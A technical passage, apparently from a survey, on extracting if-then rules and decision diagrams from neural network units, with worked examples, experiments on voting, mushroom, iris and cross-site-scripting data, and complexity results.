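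The restriction matters when some weights are negative. The rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$" fails for the example unit because $x_5$ could be on, which would lower the sum to 6. If no training case has all three inputs on, the lowest sum in the data is 9, and the rule passes. The restricted test also ignores impossible combinations, such as two bases at one DNA position, because the training data contain none.

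The restriction also removes one of the shortcuts of subset search. When every corner counts, an input with a positive weight never needs a "not" condition. With restricted data, such a condition can help by selecting different cases. Suppose the data contain the pattern 11011, for which the example unit's sum is 8, so "$x_1$ and $x_2$" fails. If $x_5$ is off in every training case where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on and $x_4$ is off, "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_4$" passes with a sum of at least 9. The condition "not $x_4$" does not help switch the unit on, though a reader could easily think it does. A complete search must therefore consider both forms of each condition, which raises the number of possible conjunctions from $2^n$ to $3^n$.

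The only effect of limiting a subset search to combinations found in the training data is to leave out rules, whereas the patent's restriction can also let in rules that are false for unfamiliar cases.

### Votes and mushrooms

Tsukimoto tested the method on a network that had to tell Democrats from Republicans by how members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues in 1984. He trained the network by backpropagation on the 232 voting records with no missing votes and tested it on the same records, which it classified without error. He defended reusing the training records by saying that the experiment was about the extracted propositions, so the network itself should be correct. Because the network made no mistakes, the propositions' accuracy on these records equals their rate of agreement with the network.

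He repeated the experiment with 4,062 mushrooms, which the network had to classify as edible or poisonous from 22 features. In both experiments, he limited each unit's conjunctions to two conditions. He tried networks with zero, three, or four hidden units and trained each from three different sets of starting weights.

| Data | Hidden units | Accuracy of the propositions from three starting points |
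|---|---|---|
| Votes | 0 | 97.4%, 97.4%, 97.4% |
| Votes | 3 | 98.3%, 98.7%, 97.4% |
| Votes | 4 | 97.4%, 97.4%, 97.4% |
| Mushrooms | 0 | 98.5%, 98.5%, 98.5% |
| Mushrooms | 3 | 98.5%, 98.5%, 98.5% |
| Mushrooms | 4 | 98.5%, 97.0%, 97.4% |

The networks without hidden units test the approximation most directly, because their output units connect straight to the inputs. On the voting data, propositions with at most two conditions per conjunction predicted the correct party in 226 of 232 cases.

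One network with three hidden units yielded a description of a Democrat as someone who either voted against freezing physicians' fees, or voted for the budget resolution, against the ban on anti-satellite tests, and for the cut to the synthetic fuels corporation. The second alternative has three conditions, although the limit was two, because the limit applies to each unit and the description combines several units. The description of a Republican is the exact opposite. Together, the two descriptions misclassified four of the 232 members.

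The proposition extracted for mushrooms is equally short. It classifies a mushroom as edible if its gills are broad and it smells of almond or anise or has no smell, and as poisonous otherwise. It consists of three conjunctions of two conditions each, whereas Fu's KT extracted 233 rules from its mushroom network. Fu's rules correctly classified 99.6% of 1,000 new cases. Tsukimoto's proposition correctly classified 98.5% of 4,062 cases that the network had already seen, making about 61 errors. The two experiments used different networks and test cases, but they suggest that a user who accepts a somewhat higher error rate can sometimes do without most of a long rule list, although even a few errors may be too many when classifying mushrooms.

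These results show that short conjunctions can be enough on real data, but they may not be typical, since both tasks have a few features that nearly determine the answer. Tsukimoto also doesn't report results without averaging the unimportant inputs or restricting the corners to the training data, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy comes from these steps and how much from the short conjunctions.

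### Inputs that are not true or false

For continuous inputs, such as lengths, Tsukimoto first rescales each measurement to run from 0 to 1. The condition $x$ is then true to degree $x$, and "not $x$" has the value $1 - x$. "And" multiplies two values, and "or" adds them and subtracts their product. He calls the resulting expressions continuous Boolean functions.

Ordinary multiplication would break the laws of logic, because "$x$ and $x$" should mean the same as $x$, but $x \times x = x^2$. Tsukimoto therefore replaces every power of an input with the input itself. For example, "$x$ or $y$" has the value $x + y - xy$, and squaring this gives six terms that reduce to $x + y - xy$ after the replacement. The replacement ignores the difference between $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, which all rise together, so the method captures the direction of a relationship but not its exact shape. The replacement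 also makes the distance between functions behave as it does on the corners of the cube.

The algorithm rounds the inputs to 0 or 1 and then finds the conjunctions as before. For example, it treats a training case with inputs 0.7 and 0.1 as the corner (1, 0). The unrounded values matter again only when someone applies the finished propositions.

Tsukimoto tested the method on irises, which the network had to sort into three species by sepal and petal length and width. He used networks with two or three hidden units and three sets of starting weights for each size. The extracted propositions were 94.7% accurate in five of the six runs and 95.3% accurate in the other. On the standard set of 150 flowers, those figures correspond to 142 and 143 correct classifications.

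With $c$ for petal length and $d$ for petal width, one network gave the following propositions:

- *setosa*: not $c$ and not $d$ (the petal is short and narrow)
- *versicolour*: $c$ and not $d$, or $d$ and not $c$ (the petal is long and narrow, or short and wide)
- *virginica*: $c$ and $d$ (the petal is long and wide)

A flower belongs to the species whose proposition has the highest value. For a petal with $c = 0.1$ and $d = 0.2$, the values are 0.72 for *setosa*, 0.26 for *versicolour* and 0.02 for *virginica*.

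The proposition for *versicolour* picks out medium-sized petals, although its wording misleadingly suggests petals of unusual proportions. If length and width have the same rescaled value $t$, the three propositions have the values $(1-t)^2$, $2t(1-t)$ and $t^2$. The middle value, for *versicolour*, is the highest whenever $t$ lies between one third and two thirds. The propositions therefore classify most flowers correctly.

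### Keeping a few features and voting on the rest

Another way to approximate a network is to limit the number of inputs its rules can use. Mereani and Howe did this in *Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features* (2019) for a network that detects cross-site scripting, an attack that injects malicious code into a web page. The network had ten hidden units and 34 true-or-false inputs, such as whether a script contains the word "alert" or the character "<". They trained it on 19,122 scripts, about a quarter of them malicious, and set aside another 24,096 for testing.

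A complete table of the network's answers would have $2^{34}$ rows, or about 17 billion. Mereani and Howe ranked the features by how much they helped predict whether a script was malicious, then built tables for only the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12 or 16. To fill in a row, they took 1,024 random scripts from the training set and set the chosen features of each to match the row. They ran the network on these and entered its most common answer. A standard procedure for simplifying Boolean functions then turned the table into rules.

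Their method has much in common with Tsukimoto's, although it never examines the weights. Entering the majority answer is the same as averaging the network's yes-or-no answers and rounding at 0.5, so each table holds the nearest Boolean function of the chosen features for that sample. If we keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the example unit and vary the others evenly, the unit is on in six of the eight cases where both are on, in one of eight where only one is on, and in none where both are off. The table therefore reduces to "$x_1$ and $x_2$", which Tsukimoto's averaging also gives.

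The number of network runs grows exponentially with the number of features kept. Four features require 16,384 runs, and 16 require about 67 million. For features outside the table, Mereani and Howe first tried random values, but the samples did not resemble likely inputs and the network returned its default answer too often. They got better results with real scripts, and report that the extracted rules had accuracy and precision comparable to the network's.

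Overwriting features in real scripts can still create impossible inputs. The top 16 features include both "&" and "&#". If each one records whether those characters occur, no script can have "&#" without "&", yet a quarter of the 65,536 rows have that combination. The network still produces an output for each of these rows, and the simplified rules have to reproduce it. A program could instead ignore those outputs and give each row whichever value makes the rules shorter.

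## Exact alternatives to a list of rules

No exact list of separate conjunctions can be shorter than a unit's list of minimal rules. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, prove the same for any set of rules without negation. A shorter exact description must therefore take another form, which can nest the conditions, count how many of them hold, or arrange them in a diagram that tests the inputs one at a time.

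### Nesting and counting conditions

Liu and colleagues use three procedures to find such expressions. They start from the converted form of the unit, with the inputs sorted from heaviest to lightest and a threshold $\theta$ that the sum has to reach rather than exceed. They also assume that the weights are whole numbers. Any weights with finitely many digits can be made whole by multiplying them all by the same number. The example unit has weights 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 on $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, "not $x_5$" and $x_4$, and is on when the sum is at least 12, which is the same as exceeding 11.5 because all its sums are whole numbers.

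The first procedure looks for a nested form, which works like a chain of if-then-else decisions about one input at a time. It applies two tests to the heaviest remaining input:

1. If its weight reaches the threshold alone ($w_1 \geq \theta$), the input is enough by itself. The procedure writes "$x_1$ or ..." and continues with the other inputs and the same threshold.
2. If the other weights together fall short of the threshold ($w_2 + \dots + w_n < \theta$), the input is necessary. The procedure writes "$x_1$ and ...", subtracts $w_1$ from the threshold, and continues with the other inputs.

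If neither test succeeds, the unit has no nested form. The procedure only needs to test the heaviest input at each step, because if any input is sufficient by itself, so is the heaviest, and if any input is necessary, so is the heaviest. Each step removes one input, so the running time is polynomial.

For example, a unit might have inputs $x_1$ to $x_6$ with weights 5, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a threshold of 10. Without $x_1$, the other weights total only 8, so $x_1$ is necessary and the rest must reach 5. Without $x_2$, the last four weights total only 4, so $x_2$ is also necessary and the last four must reach 1. Any one of them can do that. The single rule condition "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and ($x_3$ or $x_4$ or $x_5$ or $x_6$)" therefore replaces the four separate rules that Tsukimoto's method gives for this unit.

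The second procedure looks for a rule of the form "at least $k$ of the $n$ conditions hold", the M-of-N form that Towell and Shavlik preferred to SUBSET's long lists. For each $k$ from 2 to $n$, it checks whether the $k$ lightest weights reach the threshold and the $k-1$ heaviest do not. If so, any $k$ conditions are enough and fewer are never enough. This requires at most $2n$ sums. For the unit with 20 equal weights that needs 11 of its inputs, the check succeeds at $k = 11$, so one statement replaces 167,960 rules.

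When neither form fits, the third procedure splits the problem on the heaviest input:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j \geq \theta \;\iff\; \Big(x_1 \text{ and } \sum_{j=2}^{n} w_j x_j \geq \theta - w_1\Big) \text{ or } \sum_{j=2}^{n} w_j x_j \geq \theta$$

The second half does not need the condition "not $x_1$", because a unit that is on when $x_1$ is false stays on when $x_1$ is true. The procedure then searches each half for a nested or counting form, and splits any half that has neither.

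On the example unit, it proceeds as follows:

1. No nested form fits the whole unit, since $x_1$ is not enough by itself and the other four weights total exactly 12 without it. No counting form fits either, because three conditions are enough if they are the heaviest but not if they are the lightest. The procedure splits on $x_1$.
2. With $x_1$ on, the weights 4, 3, 3 and 2 have to reach 7. Again neither form fits, so the procedure splits on $x_2$.
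3. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ both on, the others have to reach 3. Either $x_3$ or "not $x_5$" is enough, and $x_4$ is not.
4. With $x_1$ on but no help from $x_2$, the weights 3, 3 and 2 have to reach 7. They total 8, so all three are necessary.
5. Without $x_1$, the other four have to reach 12, which is their total, so all four are necessary.

Put together, the unit is on if

$$x_1 \text{ and } [\,x_2 \text{ and } (x_3 \text{ or not } x_5), \text{ or } x_3 \text{ and } x_4 \text{ and not } x_5\,], \quad \text{or} \quad x_2 \text{ and } x_3 \text{ and } x_4 \text{ and not } x_5$$

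Multiplying out the brackets gives exactly the unit's four minimal rules, three that include $x_1$ and one that does not.

The nested expression contains 11 conditions, compared with 14 in the separate rules. Grouping the rules by hand gives a shorter expression, "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and ($x_3$ or not $x_5$), or $x_3$ and $x_4$ and not $x_5$ and ($x_1$ or $x_2$)", which has nine.

### How a small weight can hide a simple form

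In the worst case, the splitting takes exponential time and writes an expression of exponential size. One superfluous input can cause this. Liu and colleagues' unit with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29 is on exactly when at least three of its first six inputs are. But the counting procedure tests all seven inputs together, and the three lightest weights, 10, 10 and 1, total only 21, so the test for $k = 3$ fails. No other $k$ works, so the procedure falls back on splitting and produces a nested expression with 34 conditions. That is fewer than the 60 conditions in the 20 separate rules, but "at least 3 of these 6" has only six.

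The effect grows quickly with the number of inputs. For example, the 11-of-20 unit could have weights of 10, a threshold of 110, and an added twenty-first input with weight 1. The new input never changes the output, because the other inputs always contribute a multiple of 10. But the procedure no longer detects the counting form, and its expression has 92,378 separate branches.

When a shorter result justifies a much longer running time, Liu and colleagues suggest also trying a split on the input with the smallest weight and keeping whichever result is shorter. In the seven-input unit, this split immediately removes the problematic weight. Both halves then have the form "at least 3 of 6" and simplify to a single statement.

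Nested forms are rare among threshold units. Liu and colleagues show that there are at most $n! \cdot 5^n$ nested functions of $n$ inputs, while there are at least $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ threshold functions. With 20 inputs, fewer than one threshold function in $10^{24}$ is nested. But trained units are not a random sample of these functions, and Liu and colleagues cite reports that many functions in biology are nested.

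### Cells, votes and mushrooms

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues gave up exactness to keep the expressions short. They allowed at most three conditions in any conjunction and left out the counting procedure. For a unit with weights 5, 3, 3, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 10, these limits give "$x_1$ and [$x_2$ and ($x_3$ or $x_4$ or $x_5$), or $x_3$ and ($x_4$ or $x_5$)]". The expression misses the pattern in which only $x_1$ is off, although the other four weights add up to 10, which meets the threshold.

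They trained networks of three different designs on each dataset and combined the expressions of the separate units. The first dataset was artificial, with 16,384 random samples of 15 true-or-false inputs. Five of the inputs determined the answer through a nested rule from a model of the mammalian cell cycle, and the other ten were noise. All three networks yielded the correct rule. On the congressional voting records that Tsukimoto had used, all three yielded the same description of a Democrat that he had found.

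The networks trained on 5,644 mushrooms again agreed. Their rule classifies a mushroom as edible if its spore print is not green and it either smells of almond or anise or has no smell. The rule was right for 99.7% of the mushrooms used in training. Most of this accuracy comes from smell, since C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, found a rule that uses smell alone and is right for 98.7%.

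Liu and colleagues also checked Tsukimoto's mushroom proposition, which uses gill size instead of spore colour. They report that it is 95.6% accurate on the 4,062 mushrooms he used and 94.5% accurate on all 5,644. Tsukimoto reported 98.5%, and Liu and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

The length of a rule also depended on when training stopped. One network gave the same short mushroom rule at training errors of 0.0228 and 0.00258. When the error fell further, to 0.00086, the rule had more than 20 conditions, even with the limit of three per conjunction. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, in which a network adapts to accidental details of its training data.

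### Decision diagrams

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is another exact form, and it avoids the trouble with small weights. To evaluate one, we start at a single point and take the inputs in a fixed order, following one arrow if the input is true and another if it is false, until we reach "on" or "off". *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) describes such a diagram as a set of states and measures its width by the largest number of states reachable after any number of inputs.

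If a diagram kept a separate path for every combination of inputs, its width would double with each input. A diagram of a threshold unit can avoid this by merging paths that have the same running sum. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) describes what remains after the first few inputs are read as a smaller threshold unit. The inputs already read affect only this unit's threshold, not its weights, so two paths with the same sum at that point leave the same smaller unit.

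If the weights are positive whole numbers, the running sum is one of 0, 1, ..., $\theta - 1$ until the unit is certain to be on. A diagram therefore needs at most $n\theta$ decision points, or 60 for the example unit. For weights of either sign, Shi and colleagues state that the diagram's size and construction time grow at most in proportion to $nW$, where $W$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold.

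The actual diagram is often much smaller, because different sums can also leave equivalent units. In the example unit, having only $x_1$ on after two inputs leaves 7 to reach, and having only $x_2$ on leaves 8. The remaining weights are 3, 3 and 2, so both cases require all three conditions and can share a state. After all such mergers, the diagram has eight decision points, labelled A to H here:

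| Point | What is known so far | Input read | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | $x_1$ | B | C |
| B | $x_1$ is on | $x_2$ | D | E |
| C | $x_1$ is off | $x_2$ | E | off |
| D | $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on | $x_3$ | on | F |
| E | exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is on | $x_3$ | G | off |
| F | $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on, $x_3$ is off | $x_5$ | off | on |
| G | one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is on, and $x_3$ is on | $x_5$ | off | H |
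| H | as at G, and $x_5$ is off | $x_4$ | on | off |

The pattern 10110 leads from A through B, E, G and H to "on", and 11001 leads through B, D and F to "off".

For the unit that needs 11 of 20 equal inputs, the diagram only has to represent the running count, and it has 110 decision points. Adding a superfluous input with a small weight doesn't change the diagram's size, because that input makes no difference at any state and is left out. The seven-input unit on which Liu and colleagues' counting test failed has a diagram with 12 decision points, all for its first six inputs. The second version of COOP, Bader and colleagues' search program, used a similar idea when it looked for equivalent branches, but its output was still a list of rules.

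According to *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (2026), almost all Boolean functions need diagrams of exponential size, including some that have very compact formulas. Diagrams for threshold units with small whole-number weights avoid exponential size because the units' sums take few different values.

The same states make it possible to calculate how often a unit is on without trying all its input patterns. Let $T(i, s)$ be the probability that the inputs from $i$ onwards contribute at least $s$, and let $p_i$ be the probability that condition $i$ holds. If the inputs are independent, then

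$$T(i, s) = p_i\,T(i+1,\, s - w_i) + (1 - p_i)\,T(i+1,\, s)$$

Liu and colleagues fill in a table of these values in time that grows as $n\theta$, apart from polynomial factors. For the example unit, with every input equally likely to be on or off, the probability of "on" is 7/16 when $x_1$ is true and 1/16 when it is false. They call such statements probabilistic rules, which are less informative than the full function but stay short and include rare cases. For a small network that is on only when all of its 20 inputs are, an extended version of the method returned the exact probability, about one in a million. In 100 runs of a sampling program, each with 100 random inputs, the network was never on.

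### What real-valued weights cost

The bound of $nW$ is pseudo-polynomial, meaning it is polynomial in the numerical size of the weights but not in the number of digits needed to write them. Trained weights usually have many digits, and adding one decimal digit to every weight makes the whole-number weights, and therefore the bound, ten times as large.

With arbitrary real weights, every combination of inputs may have a different sum. An algorithm that Chan and Darwiche published in 2003 still limits the diagram to the order of $2^{n/2}$ decision points instead of $2^n$. The first half of the inputs can produce at most $2^{n/2}$ different sums. After that, the diagram needs fewer and fewer decision points at each step, because the few remaining inputs can add only a few different totals, so most of the earlier sums lead to the same results and can be merged. For 20 inputs, $2^{n/2}$ is about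 a thousand, but for 256 inputs it is about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Shi and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so a much better general bound is unlikely. They report that a system Choi, Shi, Shih and Darwiche built on this algorithm in 2019 could handle only dozens of inputs.

The alternative is to shorten the weights. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes the usual method, which multiplies all the weights by a constant and drops the remaining decimals. The diagram is then exact for the shortened weights, but these may not compute the same function as the original ones. Shi and colleagues use a unit with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 that is on when the sum is at least 0.52. Multiplying by 10 and truncating gives weights 11, 9 and −10 and a threshold of 5, and the new unit agrees with the old one on all eight input patterns. Truncating without multiplying gives weights 1, 0 and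 −1 and a threshold of 0, so the unit is wrongly on when every input is off.

To see how much precision a trained unit needs, Shi and colleagues trained single units to tell handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. Each unit had 256 inputs, far too many for the exact algorithm. Over ten training runs, accuracy averaged 98.6% when weights had two digits of precision and about 97.8% when they had one. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Coarse weights can therefore classify well, but the results don't show how many images the coarse and original units classify differently, which matters if the purpose is to explain the original.

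Another option is to train the network with coarse weights from the start. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) encode networks with one-bit weights as decision diagrams to verify their behaviour. If every weight is +1 or −1, a unit with $n$ inputs of 0 or 1 has at most $n+1$ different sums, so its diagram has at most on the order of $n^2$ decision points. Other papers, such as *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023), develop better ways to build diagrams for ordinary threshold units.

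### Reading a diagram and querying it

A person can follow the eight decision points in the example unit's diagram without much trouble. But a diagram is short because its paths share parts, and a reader who wants rules has to separate the paths again. The diagram for the 11-of-20 unit has only 110 decision points, yet 167,960 paths lead to "on", as many as there are minimal rules. The paths are also longer than the rules. One path through the example diagram is "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_3$ and not $x_5$", where "not $x_3$" records which arrow the path followed but doesn't help switch the unit on.

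Larger diagrams are useful mainly because a program can answer questions about them quickly. Deciding whether an input ever affects a unit is NP-hard given only the weights, according to Shi and colleagues, but takes time proportional to the diagram's size once the diagram exists. The same holds for counting the patterns that switch the unit on and for finding the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse a decision.

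Shi and colleagues answered such questions about whole image-recognition networks by compiling them into sentential decision diagrams, a more compact relative of the OBDD. One network that distinguished zeros from ones became a diagram with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections, too large for anyone to read. But a program used the diagram to find three white pixels in an image of a zero that guaranteed the answer "zero", whatever the other 253 pixels were. When the researchers changed the other pixels to make the image look like a one, the network still classified it as a zero. They also compared two networks that distinguished ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.2% and 96.9%. Averaged over all possible images, reversing the first network's decision took 11.8 pixel changes, while reversing the second's took only 3.6.

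More compact diagrams could extend this kind of analysis to larger functions. *Factor Rank* (2026) describes tree decision diagrams, a recent generalisation of OBDDs that supports the same operations and can be significantly smaller. Smaller diagrams aren't necessarily easier to read, though.

All these exact forms assume a unit with two possible outputs, but many modern units have more. A ReLU unit outputs 0 when its weighted sum is below the bias, and otherwise the amount by which the sum exceeds it. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) gives an example of a ReLU unit with three different outputs even though its inputs are all 0 or 1, so no assignment of "true" and "false" can represent it. This report's example unit would have six different outputs, from 0 to 5.5, if it were a ReLU unit. A diagram could still show exactly when the output is above 0, but the input to a later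 unit also depends on how far above 0 it is.

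## Combining the rules of separate units into rules for the network

The rules for an output unit refer to the hidden units that feed it, as in "if $h_1$ and not $h_2$, then the output is on". Such a rule is hard to interpret if nobody knows what $h_1$ and $h_2$ stand for. The usual remedy is substitution, in which a program replaces each hidden unit with one of that unit's confirming rules, and each negated hidden unit with one of its disconfirming rules, which guarantee that the unit is off. The program does this for every combination of rules, then deletes the impossible and redundant results. In a deeper network, it works through the layers in turn until only inputs remain in the if-parts.

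### A network with two hidden units

Suppose the example unit, with its four confirming rules, is the hidden unit $h_1$. A second hidden unit, $h_2$, has weights 3, 2 and 2 on $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ and a bias of 4.5. It is on when $x_3$ and at least one of $x_4$ and $x_5$ are true, so its two disconfirming rules are "not $x_3$" and "not $x_4$ and not $x_5$". The output unit has a weight of 4 on $h_1$, a weight of −4 on $h_2$ and a bias of 3. Its only confirming rule is "$h_1$ and not $h_2$".

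Four rules for $h_1$ and two for "not $h_2$" give eight combinations:

| Rule for $h_1$ | Combined with "not $x_3$" | Combined with "not $x_4$ and not $x_5$" |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ | contradictory | $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ and not $x_4$ and not $x_5$ |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_3$ and not $x_5$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_4$ and not $x_5$ |
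| $x_1$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$ and not $x_5$ | contradictory | contradictory |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$ and not $x_5$ | contradictory | contradictory |

Five of the eight rules require some input to be both true and false, so no input pattern can satisfy them. They lengthen the list without changing which patterns it covers. Of the other three, the longest is subsumed by the rule below it in the table. That leaves two rules, which cover the patterns 11000, 11010 and 11100. If every unit is either fully on or fully off, these are exactly the patterns that switch the output on.

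The number of combinations is the product of the hidden units' rule counts. If three hidden units have 100 rules each, one output rule that mentions all three becomes a million conjunctions. Liu and colleagues warn that combining the functions of separate units can produce a very complicated result.

### How errors pass from one layer to the next

The kind of error that a missing rule for a hidden unit causes depends on how the program treats "not $h_2$". Suppose the program uses disconfirming rules but has missed "not $x_4$ and not $x_5$". The output then has only the rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_3$ and not $x_5$", which is correct but doesn't cover the input 11100.

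SUBSET, however, lists only the rules that switch a unit on, so "not $h_2$" has to mean that none of the known rules for $h_2$ holds. $h_2$ has two rules, "$x_3$ and $x_4$" and "$x_3$ and $x_5$". If the search misses the second, $h_2$ appears to be off for the pattern 11101. Since $h_1$ is on, the combined rules then give a false positive for the output unit.

With a cap of three conditions, KT misses the last two rules for $h_1$, but this doesn't affect the rules for the network because every combination that includes either of them is contradictory.

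Even complete lists can give wrong results when a hidden unit is only partly on. For the pattern 11000, $h_1$ outputs 0.62, which is counted as 1 in the rules. The output unit receives about 2.4, less than its bias of 3, so it is off, contrary to one of the rules. If the hidden units had a steepness of 5, the rules would be right for all 32 patterns, but they would describe a modified network.

KT's stricter levels, which count a hidden unit as on above 0.9 and off below 0.1, would also avoid the false positive. But $h_2$ outputs 0.18 for 11100, which is neither on nor off by these levels, so KT would miss this pattern even though it switches the output on.

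### Rewriting, searching directly or keeping the names

KT rewrites its rules by substitution. It has already searched for disconfirming rules, so it doesn't have to treat a missing rule as proof that a unit is off. It also uses the conflicts it deduces between hidden units to avoid some contradictory combinations.

Saito and Nakano avoided substitution by searching directly for combinations of inputs that give a particular output. They ran the whole network, so they never had to round the hidden units to 0 or 1. But a direct search can't use the simple worst-case test, which requires each input to always push a unit in the same direction. In the network above, $x_3$ helps switch on both $h_1$, which raises the output, and $h_2$, which lowers it, so whether $x_3$ raises or lowers the output depends on the other inputs.

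Their two-run check can therefore accept a false rule even in this small network. In the version with steep hidden units, the candidate "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$" passes because the output is on when only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on, and off when $x_5$ is added. But the rule fails for 11110, where $x_3$ and $x_4$ together switch on $h_2$. A program that can only run the network has to try all four settings of $x_3$ and $x_4$ to verify the rule, and each additional input left out of the rule doubles the number of runs.

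Towell and Shavlik could leave the hidden units in their rules because they built their networks from prior rules that supplied names for those units. In an abbreviated set of rules that SUBSET extracted for promoters, a DNA sequence is a promoter if it has two binding regions, minus35 and minus10. Twelve rules define minus10 and eight define minus35. Five of those eight refer directly to bases, and the other three each require two of the hidden units minus35a, minus35b and minus35d. Five rules define each of these hidden units.

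That makes 36 rules. Substitution would turn the eight rules for minus35 into 5 + 3 × 25 = 80 conjunctions, and combining these with the twelve rules for minus10 would give 960, before any deletions. Naming the units saves a lot of space because each definition appears only once.

The extracted rules also let a reader compare the trained network with the original rules. The original rules also had a requirement called conformation, which concerned the twist of the DNA, but Towell and Shavlik found that the network had learned not to use it. The comparison also shows why the units' names should be interpreted carefully. In the original rules, any one of four base patterns was enough for minus35. The extracted rules require two of the lettered units, so if these units stand for the four patterns, as their names suggest, each is now only partial evidence.

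### Reducing the combined list

Substitution can leave a much longer list of rules than necessary, even without contradictory or subsumed rules. The output in the example is off whenever $h_1$ is off or $h_2$ is on, so its disconfirming rules are the eight that guarantee $h_1$ is off and the two that guarantee $h_2$ is on. Each of the ten has two conditions, and none subsumes another. Yet four rules cover the same patterns: the output is off if $x_1$ is false, if $x_2$ is false, if $x_5$ is true, or if $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both true.

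Lehmann and colleagues' basic clean-up procedure deletes contradictory rules, repeated conditions and subsumed rules until there are none left to delete. These deletions never change what the list computes. If no rule contains a negated condition, the result is also the unique shortest list, as it is for a single threshold unit in its converted form. The rules for a network often don't meet this requirement, because the same input can appear as a plain condition in one rule and a negated one in another, as $x_3$ does in the ten rules above.

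A stronger reduction has been proposed for lists with negation. The ten rules include "$x_3$ and $x_5$" and "not $x_3$ and $x_5$", so the value of $x_3$ makes no difference when $x_5$ is true. The procedure drops "not $x_3$" from the second rule, leaving "$x_5$", which subsumes three other rules, so seven remain. The procedure then stops, because it looks only for pairs of rules that contain opposite conditions and in which the other conditions of one rule all appear in the other rule. It cannot find "not $x_1$", which follows only from three rules together: "not $x_1$ and not $x_3$", "not $x_1$ and not $x_4$", and "$x_3$ and $x_4$".

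Lehmann and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds every minimal rule, which would include the four short ones here. It starts from a complete table of the network's outputs instead of the weights, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A second program then selects from these rules, either by a full search, which guarantees the shortest list, or by a quicker method that repeatedly adds the rule covering the most patterns not yet covered. In one of their examples, the quicker method gave five or six rules for the same function, depending on how it broke ties.

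In a small test with invented facts about the Loch Ness monster, the pairwise reduction cut 72 rules to the five used to generate the data. Lehmann and colleagues call their results fundamental and do not claim they are directly usable in practice.

When rules can include negated conditions, there may be more than one shortest list. For example, an output unit might be on when $a$ and $c$ are both true or both false, and also when $a$ is false and $b$ and $c$ are true. Two rules cover the cases where $a$ and $c$ match, and the third can be either "$b$ and $c$" or "$b$ and not $a$". No shorter list covers exactly these cases. Two correct programs can therefore extract different rules from the same network, and a rule missing from one list may still be true.

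### Whether a network is ever on

One can easily find out whether any input switches on a single unit by adding up its positive weights and comparing the total with the bias. Liu and colleagues prove that the same question is NP-hard for a network with one hidden layer, even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. An algorithm that always answered it in polynomial time would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

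Their proof translates a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into a network. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", with at most three conditions each, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all the clauses at once. The translation goes as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input.
2. Each clause becomes a hidden unit, with weight 1 for a plain condition and −1 for a negated one. The bias is 0.5 minus the number of negated conditions. For "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", the unit is on when $a + b - c > -0.5$, which fails only if $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true.
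3. The output unit has weight 1 on every hidden unit. With $L$ clauses, its bias is $L - 0.5$, so it is on only if all the hidden units are.

The output can therefore be switched on exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

The difficulty lies in substituting the hidden units' rules into the output's rule. Each hidden unit has at most three confirming rules, with one condition each, and a program can write them down immediately. The output's only rule requires all the hidden units, so with 100 clauses of three conditions, multiplying out gives $3^{100}$ conjunctions, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. If every conjunction is contradictory, the network is never on, and an algorithm that always produced the shortest exact list of rules would have to return an empty list. Such an algorithm would therefore also solve 3SAT.

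Liu and colleagues prove that the question stays NP-hard even with just two hidden units if the weights can be large whole numbers. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of numbers add up to exactly $b$. Both hidden units have the given numbers as weights, but $h_1$ switches on at $b$ and $h_2$ at $b + 1$. The output rule is again "$h_1$ and not $h_2$", which holds only if the total is exactly $b$.

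The problem is manageable when the weights are small whole numbers and there are few hidden units. Liu and colleagues extend their table of probabilities for a single unit to track the running sums of all the hidden units together. In the worked network, with every input equally likely to be true or false, $h_1$ is on with probability 8/32 and both hidden units are on with probability 5/32. The output is therefore on with probability 8/32 − 5/32 = 3/32, which matches the three patterns found by substitution. The table's size is proportional to the product of the hidden units' thresholds, so each additional hidden unit multiplies the amount of computation.

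### Explaining and checking the answers

Several other questions also become hard. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) examined nine tasks a user might want a program to perform, including finding a minimal reason for one decision, finding the fewest changes that would reverse it, counting the inputs that get a given output, and checking whether a feature ever matters. All nine are NP-hard for networks of threshold units and for binarized networks, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1. For decision trees, they take polynomial time, or polynomial time per answer when there may be many answers to list.

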